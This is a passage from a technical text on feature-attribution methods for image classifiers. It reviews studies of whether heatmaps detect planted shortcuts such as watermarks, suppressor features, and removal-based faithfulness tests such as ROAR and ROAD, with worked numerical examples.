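When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network's prediction or its heatmap.

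They also automated the search with SpRAy, a procedure that groups similar heatmaps. It uncovered a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when checking heatmaps one by one. The network partly recognized aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

These conclusions are secure because of the edits; the heatmaps alone would not have been enough. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) bases a similar conclusion on a heatmap. A VGG-16 network trained on the same benchmark gave high relevance to the horse watermark, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut. The reasoning is that if a network relies on the watermark, its heatmap should highlight it. But the heatmap might also highlight the watermark if the network did not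 rely on it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models use a watermark, and an attribution method highlights it for 95% of those and for 90% of the rest. The method then highlights the watermark for 95 + 810 = 905 models, of which only 95, or 10.5%, use it, compared with 10% of all models. Interpreting a highlighted watermark therefore requires knowing how often the method highlights watermarks that a model does not use.

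### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can measure such rates by training models with shortcuts they chose. Adding a mark to the images of one class does not ensure that a model learns the shortcut, because it may ignore the mark and use the rest of the picture. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or from the background alone, so it was unclear which one a correct heatmap should highlight.

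They took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels by coin toss, and added an artefact to every image with a positive label. Nothing else in the images predicts the new labels, so a model with high accuracy must be using the artefact. They trained 100 networks this way, each with a random pair of species and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy.

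Ideally, the altered region would receive all of the attribution, but none of the five methods tested consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in the region when it covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have scored 40%. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can base a negative prediction on the absence. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, which people most need help finding.

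Zhou and colleagues' standard is a little too strict. Suppose a network computes 10·a + b, where a is 1 or −1 depending on the artefact, and b measures some other property of the picture on a scale from −1 to 1. The artefact determines every classification, but b still affects the score, so a faithful method could give b up to a tenth as much attribution as the artefact. That could justify a small shortfall, though probably not one of 31 percentage points.

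These experiments measured how often the methods miss a shortcut that the model uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also measured false alarms. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a mark (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in the images of one class. To verify that a model used the mark, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the mark's class. They counted a model as using the mark if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

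They then ran both kinds of model on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The numbers below are values of SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the previous section.

| Task | Does the model use the tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
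| Hand X-rays | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Heatmaps for models that used the tag were usually closer to the ideal than heatmaps for models that did not, but often only slightly. The gradient method showed the reverse on dog breeds. Guided backpropagation detected the tag best but also produced the strongest false alarms, as expected, since it partly redraws its input. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

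### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer who does not know about the tag may never look at an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heatmaps of shortcut models and normal models on images without the mark. They concluded that the methods would not alert the engineer, but the similarity scores are less decisive. Guided backpropagation on hand X-rays scored 0.75, so its heatmaps looked much alike. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their heatmaps did differ, although those of two normal models might differ just as much. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes another way to compare shortcut models with normal ones, suggests in its subtitle that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

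Even so, an engineer would have trouble identifying the shortcut from such a difference. A heatmap assigns importance only to parts of the image being explained, so it cannot highlight a tag that is not there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) therefore looks for the evidence in the training images that influenced a prediction. In one test, the researchers planted a patch in a growing share of training images and then added it to test pictures of ships. As the share grew, the network increasingly mistook these ships for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. But the researchers already knew about the patch and had added it to the test pictures, so the experiment does not show that the method would find a patch nobody suspected.

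Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. Without that warning, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. The only group with a median of 2 had heard the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

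Feature attributions can help confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it, applies the method to images that contain it, and explains the class associated with it. The false alarms in the table suggest that even then, the user needs to compare the attributions with those for a model that does not use the shortcut.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison on a larger scale and with the horse watermark in mind. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection by adding a bright, translucent logo near the top of some images:

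- **Confounded.** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it helps to predict the class.
- **Balanced.** 50% of each have it, so it carries no information about the class.
- **No watermark.** None of the images have it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starts per split. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image.

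| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows, without any heatmap, that the confounded networks used the watermark. The balanced networks performed equally well on all three test sets.

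Clark and colleagues then explained every network's predictions on the same test images, once with the watermark and once without. They used Integrated Gradients and four other methods. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients, and Deconvolution is a forerunner of guided backpropagation. LRP-ε closely follows the formula given earlier for LRP, while LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. For each heatmap they computed

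RIW = average absolute score of the watermark's pixels / average absolute score of all pixels

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. If attributions reflected what the networks had learned about cats and dogs, the confounded networks should have had much higher values than the others. These are the averages for images with the watermark:

| Training data | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
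|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The watermarked area received about twice the average importance under all three training regimes, although Deconvolution gave it less. In the same images without the watermark, that area received 1.0 to 1.2 times the average. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave it 1.7 times the average with the watermark present.

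Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε). Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% or 3%. Training explained between 8% and 31% when networks trained without watermarks were included, but the watermark's importance was highest for those networks, which is the opposite of what would be expected if high importance revealed a shortcut. Results were similar when the watermark was placed randomly in each image.

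### Brightness and inverted colours

The watermark has sharp edges and is brighter than its surroundings. To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in the confounded networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks and showed no clear change for the third kind.

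The baseline explains much of this. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 1 for each of two pixels, a watermark pixel with value 0.9 and a neighbour with value 0.4. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scores them 0.9 and 0.4. After the inversion, their values are 0.1 and 0.6 and an equivalent model has slopes of −1, so the scores are −0.1 and −0.6. The watermark pixel's score has gone from more than twice its neighbour's to a sixth of it, although both models compute the same function of the picture. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings, with zero as the baseline. Another baseline might have changed the result for these methods, but many users also keep the defaults.

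By contrast, deconvolution highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, and LRP-αβ did so at least in the confounded networks and those trained without watermarks. Both methods seem to respond more to edges than to brightness.

In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles with separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whatever the training data. Darkening and brightening were equally good clues to the class, so a method that reflected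 the networks' use of them should have given lightness more importance in both kinds of image. Only Deconvolution did this, and only for networks trained on the confounded version.

LRP-αβ is a partial exception in the watermark experiment. Its average score was 2.0 for confounded networks and 1.7 for balanced ones, a difference visible in the plots, whereas the other methods' differences were hard to see. It also separated dark and bright images more widely in the confounded lightness networks. But it gave the watermark by far the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, so a high LRP-αβ score is not a reliable sign of a shortcut either.

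### Features that only cancel noise

The balanced networks may have used the watermark for something other than predicting the class. Where the logo covers part of a cat, a network could use neighbouring pixels of the logo to work out what is underneath. A feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in another feature is called a suppressor.

Two microphones give a simple example. One picks up a voice s together with the hum n of a fan, and the other stands next to the fan and picks up only the hum:

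x₁ = s + n  x₂ = n  f = x₁ − x₂ = s

The label depends only on the voice, which is independent of the hum, so x₂ alone gives no information about the label. The model still needs x₂. If the voice and the hum have equal variance, x₁ alone accounts for half of the variation in s, and adding x₂ accounts for the rest.

If s = 1 and n = 2, then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and f = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The gradient is (1, −1), which makes the two features look equally important. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) warns against reading weights as importance, using the same model as an example.

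Conditional Shapley values, which take the data's correlations into account, do not remove the problem. If s and n are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected output stays at 0 when only x₂ is known and becomes x₁/2 = 1.5 when only x₁ is known. Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives x₂ a score of ½ · [0 + (1 − 1.5)] = −0.25, which is closer to zero than −2.

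*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one with a statistical dependency on the target. Under that definition, any score for x₂ is a false positive. On artificial data built to match the definition, many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes the practical harm. An expert who sees an irrelevant feature ranked near the top may reject a sound model. An auditor who sees a protected attribute there may suspect discrimination, although the model may only be removing that attribute's influence from other features. Someone who tries to change the real outcome by changing a suppressor will fail.

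The opposing view is that attributions describe the model. Sarpong and Commey separate dividing up one prediction from the causal question of what an outside intervention would do. On that view, x₂'s score is correct, because f falls by 1 whenever x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. A developer also has good reason to know that the model depends on x₂. If the microphone by the fan breaks and records 0, the model returns s + n, and an explanation that gave x₂ a score of 0 would have hidden that weakness.

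The formula for f also doesn't show which features are suppressors. If x₁ were an applicant's income and x₂ their debt, both features in the same formula, x₁ − x₂, could be informative. A method that uses only the model and a baseline would produce the same scores in both cases, so no such method can meet the statistical definition.

The score for x₂ therefore describes the model correctly, but it isn't evidence that x₂ predicts the label. Someone looking for shortcuts can check that separately by testing whether the feature predicts the label on its own. In the cat and dog data, they only need to count the watermarks in each class. The watermark is a potential shortcut if the split is 80% to 20%, but not if it is 50% to 50%. Clark and colleagues point out that if a network trained on balanced data uses the watermark only to cancel noise, "correcting" it would be unnecessary and could make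 it less accurate.

However, suppression does not explain their main result. If it did, the watermark would have received more importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without it, but it received less.

### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on how prominent a structure is in the test image and little on what the network learned. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a learned shortcut. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. The watermark therefore affected their predictions, probably by shifting them towards "cat", since performance was worst when most of the marked animals were dogs. A faithful explanation of these networks should give the watermark some importance,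 even though they had learned nothing about it in training. The study compares attributions with what the watermark indicated about the class, but not with how far it moved each prediction, so it does not show that the watermark had no effect on the output.

The 3% figure also understates the effect of training. It is a share of the variation across images with and without the watermark, and the watermark causes most of that variation. Among watermarked images only, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, with the highest share for LRP-αβ. Those scores are averages over five networks, so a single network's heatmaps would be noisier. Someone with one heatmap and no control still could not tell the two kinds of network apart.

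Another limitation is the use of absolute values. Suppose four watermark pixels score +3, +2, +4 and +3 for the class "dog" in one network, and +3, −2, +2 and −3 in another. The absolute scores add up to similar totals, 12 and 10, but the signed scores add up to 12 and 0. A shortcut that consistently favours one class should produce scores like those in the first network. In the microphone example, the signed score of x₂ also averages zero over many recordings, because the hum is as often negative as positive. Signed scores might therefore have separated the training regimes better. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, and many heatmaps also use them.

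The study tested one type of small network, five methods at their default settings and one conspicuous watermark, a logo that covered about 12% of the image. In a counterexample from the horse study, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP-αβ, with the same parameters that Clark and colleagues later used, to a deep network, and the heatmap hardly responded to the copyright tag. That tag was probably much less prominent than the logo, and the network had learned from a large and varied collection of images before its training on PASCAL VOC. So a method can avoid highlighting a watermark that the network doesn't use, but a user cannot assume that it will.

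### Comparing a suspect model with a control

If a control model produces the same highlight without using the shortcut, the highlight is only weak evidence that the suspect model uses it. If the two models' heatmaps differ consistently across many of the same images, the difference must come from the models. In the cat and dog experiment, every method gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. With 1,440 test images, this difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

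The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. With LRP-αβ, a suspect network that scores 2.0 appears to rely on the watermark when compared with a balanced control that scores 1.7, but not when compared with a control trained without watermarks that scores 3.0. The control has to be trained on data in which the watermark appears equally often in both classes, so whoever builds it must know about the watermark or have a record of something that goes with it, such as the hospital that took each X-ray.

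*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a method called OSCAR. It compares three models: the suspect model, a control trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and a model trained to predict that attribute. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each image by attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

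Suppose the control ranks four regions 1, 2, 3, 4, the model that predicts sex ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2, and the suspect ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3. The rank correlation with the sex model's ranking is −0.6 for the control and 0.8 for the suspect. The suspect therefore concentrates on the regions that are useful for predicting sex, which would be a reason to investigate it. OSCAR also calculates correlations that adjust for what the models share, and tests whether the results could be due to chance.

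Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable across random starts and changed with how strongly sex and the label were linked in the training data. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified also narrowed the accuracy gap for the worst-served group. But the method needs labels for the attribute, so it can only investigate a shortcut that someone has thought of. Its evidence is also correlational, since two models may rely on the same region for different reasons. If the control learned the same shortcut, for example because the tag was linked to the label in both training sets, the comparison will not reveal it.

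Once a specific shortcut is suspected, testing the model's predictions can settle whether it relies on that feature, without a heatmap. The test can add or remove the feature, as with the horse tag, or break its link with the label. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) breaks the link. It trains networks on handwritten digits in which every 6 has a watermark, and includes a test set with the watermark on 20% of images, chosen at random from all digits. A network that relies on the watermark should do worse on this set. Such a test set is easy to make for a watermark but much harder for sex in a brain scan, because clinicians generally cannot identify the relevant features by eye and nobody knows which pixels to edit.

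## Testing an explanation by removing features

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer labeled it a horse, so it must have relied on the tag. Removing features can test any attribution in the same way, because if the features it ranks highest mattered, the prediction should change without them. Removal tests are the standard way to measure faithfulness because they require only the model and the explanation, not the correct answer, but their results are harder to interpret than the idea suggests.

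### The main measures

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review reads "Superb, hardly flawed". These are the model's outputs for every combination of words left in place:

| Words left | Output |
|---|---|
| superb, hardly, flawed | 0.9 |
| superb, hardly | 0.9 |
| superb, flawed | 0.5 |
| hardly, flawed | 0.8 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| hardly | 0.5 |
| flawed | 0.1 |
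| none | 0.5 |

The Shapley values for this table are 0.30 for "superb", 0.25 for "hardly" and −0.15 for "flawed". Leave-one-out, a simpler method, scores each word by how much the output drops when only that word is removed. These scores are 0.1 for "superb", 0.4 for "hardly" and 0 for "flawed". The most important word is therefore "superb" by Shapley values but "hardly" by leave-one-out.

A deletion curve tracks the model's output as testers remove features, starting with the highest-ranked. The successive outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 with the Shapley ranking and 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 with the leave-one-out ranking. A faster fall is better, so testers usually report the area under the curve or its average height. An insertion curve tracks the output as testers add features back to an empty input in the same order, and a faster rise is better.

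Two related measures look at a single set R of top-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without R, and low sufficiency, because R alone nearly preserves it.

Infidelity uses the scores themselves as well as their order. It is the mean squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

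infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here, I is a change to the input, φ is the list of scores, and φ·I is the predicted change in the output. When I removes whole words, φ·I is the sum of their scores. For "superb", the fall predicted from the Shapley values is 0.30 and the actual fall is 0.1, so the squared gap is 0.04. The squared gap is 0.0225 for each of the other two words, and the average of the three is 0.028.

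| Measure | Better if | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve, average height | Low | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| Insertion curve, average height | High | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top word | High | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency of the top word | Low | 0 | 0.4 |
| Infidelity, removing one word | Low | 0.028 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing two words | Low | 0.045 | 0.113 |

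Each explanation scores better than the other in three of the comparisons. The word "superb" is enough on its own to produce a positive verdict, but the review is still classified as positive when it is removed. "Hardly" has no effect on its own, but removing it leaves the model's output balanced between positive and negative. Leave-one-out gets a perfect infidelity score when single words are removed because the measure repeats the calculation that produced its scores. When two words are removed together, it scores worse than the other explanation.

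### Why a blank patch can change the prediction

All these measures assume that removing a feature takes away its information and does nothing else. But an image cannot have a missing pixel, so the tester has to fill each removed pixel with black, grey or some other colour. The prediction may then change only because the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

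The errors can also be biased in one direction, a distortion called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution computed from such outputs would credit the irrelevant parts with the diagnosis.

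They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on randomly masked inputs. If a classifier finds a tumour in half of the clean scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the measure (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The measure is 0 if the share of scans assigned to each class stays the same after masking. It is easy to compute, but it misses errors that cancel out, for instance when masking makes the model misclassify as many healthy scans as tumour scans.

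### Removing features and retraining (ROAR)

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered pictures familiar. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
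4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution. A random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model, serve as controls.

On three large collections of photographs, removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. The edge detector did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

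The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies entirely on a hospital's tag, and an attribution correctly ranks the tag first. ROAR erases the tag and trains a new network, which learns to use the bones instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the attribution gets a poor score even though it was faithful to the original classifier.

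Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the original, but reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. They add that testing several removal levels should reveal when a whole set of redundant features has been removed. This argument supports ROAR's good scores better than its bad ones. A score no better than random shows that the rest of the image still contained enough information to learn the task, which is weak evidence that the attribution was wrong about the original network.

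Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration uses artificial data with 16 features, four of which carry information about the label, and a ranking that removes the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed. With retraining, it held until the informative ones began to be removed, which Hooker and colleagues count as the correct result. But all 16 features share a noise term, and the best linear fit uses the 12 as suppressors to cancel it. The original model did depend on them, so the test without retraining correctly measured that model's dependence, while ROAR measured the information in the data.

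### Filling the gaps realistically (ROAD)

Another weakness of ROAR is that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) discovered in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels selected by a good attribution blanks out the object, and the retrained network can classify the image from the position of the blank. To measure the leak, they trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels an attribution had selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full images.

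Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), hides the gaps:

1. Remove the chosen pixels.
2. Set each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, solve all the equations together.
3. Add a little random noise, so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.
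4. Run the original model on the result, without retraining.

For example, if the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus noise.

Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight attribution methods when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. With average-colour filling and retraining, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and that method came first in both orders. Retraining also no longer made much difference, as rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders. Skipping it cut the time to test one method from 78 minutes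 to 33 seconds.

ROAD answers the main objection to ROAR because it tests the model that the attribution explains. However, consistency does not prove that the rankings are right, and the method is limited to images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and the columns of a loan application have no such neighbours.

Both tests also seem to reward blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, and shows that simple processing of the maps that made no use of the model often improved ROAR and ROAD scores. A likely reason is that scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their surroundings than a solid patch. In a separate ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input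 Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP ranked the pixels for removal, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better, and another method did as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. Hooker and colleagues had likewise noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects. Part of ROAR's well-known result may therefore reflect the texture of the maps rather than their faithfulness.

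### Correcting the model's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model or the masked inputs. Their method, MCal, runs the model on clean inputs and on randomly masked copies, then fits a linear correction, z → Wz + b, to the raw class scores z so that the corrected prediction for a masked copy matches the original prediction for the clean input. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, the correction has only 20 parameters, 16 in W and four in b, and fitting them took seconds.

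They tried this on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables. Fitting a separate correction for each share of masked features often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the whole model did, but a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining. Models designed to accept missing values did not reliably avoid the bias. On two of the tabular data sets, the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, made it worse.

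The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency. But the correction trains the model to keep its original answer on masked inputs, so sufficiency should improve even for a mediocre ranking. Comprehensiveness fell, which Sridhar and colleagues interpret as a sign of a robust model, although in a test of explanations it would count against the explanations. The training target also stays "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour. Deploying the original model while explaining the corrected one is open to the same objection as ROAR.

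### A case study with breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a classifier that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The dataset had 1,022 scans, of which 116 were for testing. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to set how much each patch influences the others.

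They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods. Lower values are better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients.

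| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random, and even the best methods are barely better than random. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random. The black value was far outside the range of the real scans, so it probably disrupted the classifier wherever the patches were.

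Poolpol and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks depending on the protocol. This is less certain than the collapse of the difference from random, because the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap in every column. They prefer attention masking as the most principled form of removal, and it does avoid strange colours. But it doesn't guarantee that the network handles missing patches well, as the XGBoost result shows.

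A second pitfall is comparing a method that explains the score of one class, such as Grad-CAM, with raw attention weights, which give the same map for every class. On the deletion test, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and attention from the last layer scored 0.407. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, so much of its lead came from explaining a specific class. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. This does not invalidate a test of faithfulness, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger model.

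### The right output by another route

A map can do well on a removal test even though the network reaches its prediction differently on the altered images than on the original. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak but also has a detector for feathery texture. A map could pick scattered fragments that activate the texture detector, and the network would again output "bird" without using the beak, which decided the original prediction.

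To see whether the insertion test gives high scores to such maps, they built an optimizer that searches directly for the map with the best insertion curve. Its maps were noisy fragments, but on 3,000 ImageNet photographs they scored 0.729 with the network VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

They then tested which internal route the prediction had taken:

1. On the original image, switch off the internal channels that support the prediction most, one by one, until its probability has halved.
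2. Repeat the insertion test with those channels off.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

If a map restores the prediction through the original channels, the ratio should be low. It was 0.79 and 0.82 for the optimized maps on the two networks, and between 0.36 and 0.46 for Grad-CAM and the other established methods in the comparison. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect.

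The ratio may exaggerate the difference, since a very confident prediction can lose some support without its probability falling much. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The internal activations for the optimized maps were much further from the original ones. When the optimizer started from a completely black image, it still produced the requested class for 93% to 100% of targets across five convolutional networks, so it must have been creating the evidence itself.

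The finding mainly concerns maps tuned to the insertion test, since ordinary methods kept to the original channels much better. As a remedy, Zhang and McMillan propose a filter that blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its original value. With this filter, the ratio fell to 0.36 and 0.42, and insertion scores were still above Grad-CAM's. On a vision transformer, a similar ratio did not separate the optimized maps (0.45) from two established methods (0.46 and 0.47), so the check is not yet general.

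It also sets a stricter standard than some attribution methods are designed to meet, since Integrated Gradients and Shapley values by design do not depend on how the model computes its output internally. That computation matters to someone looking for the internal cause of an error, but may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the input.

### The measures disagree

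Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) assessed the reliability of the measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, as researchers do for psychological tests. They applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They then scored the maps using deletion curves and the correlation between pixels' scores in a map and the effects of changing those pixels.

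When the most important pixels were removed first, either SHAP or gradient times input ranked highest, depending on the fill colour. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best methods. This is partly because the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling these with the average colour destroys little information. Two measures meant to capture faithfulness also agreed poorly from image to image, with correlations between 0 and 0.34.

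Individual measures also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the best result was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often require. A precise average over thousands of images can therefore be a poor guide to the heatmap for one patient. The study used a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such unreliability can occur, not that it always does.

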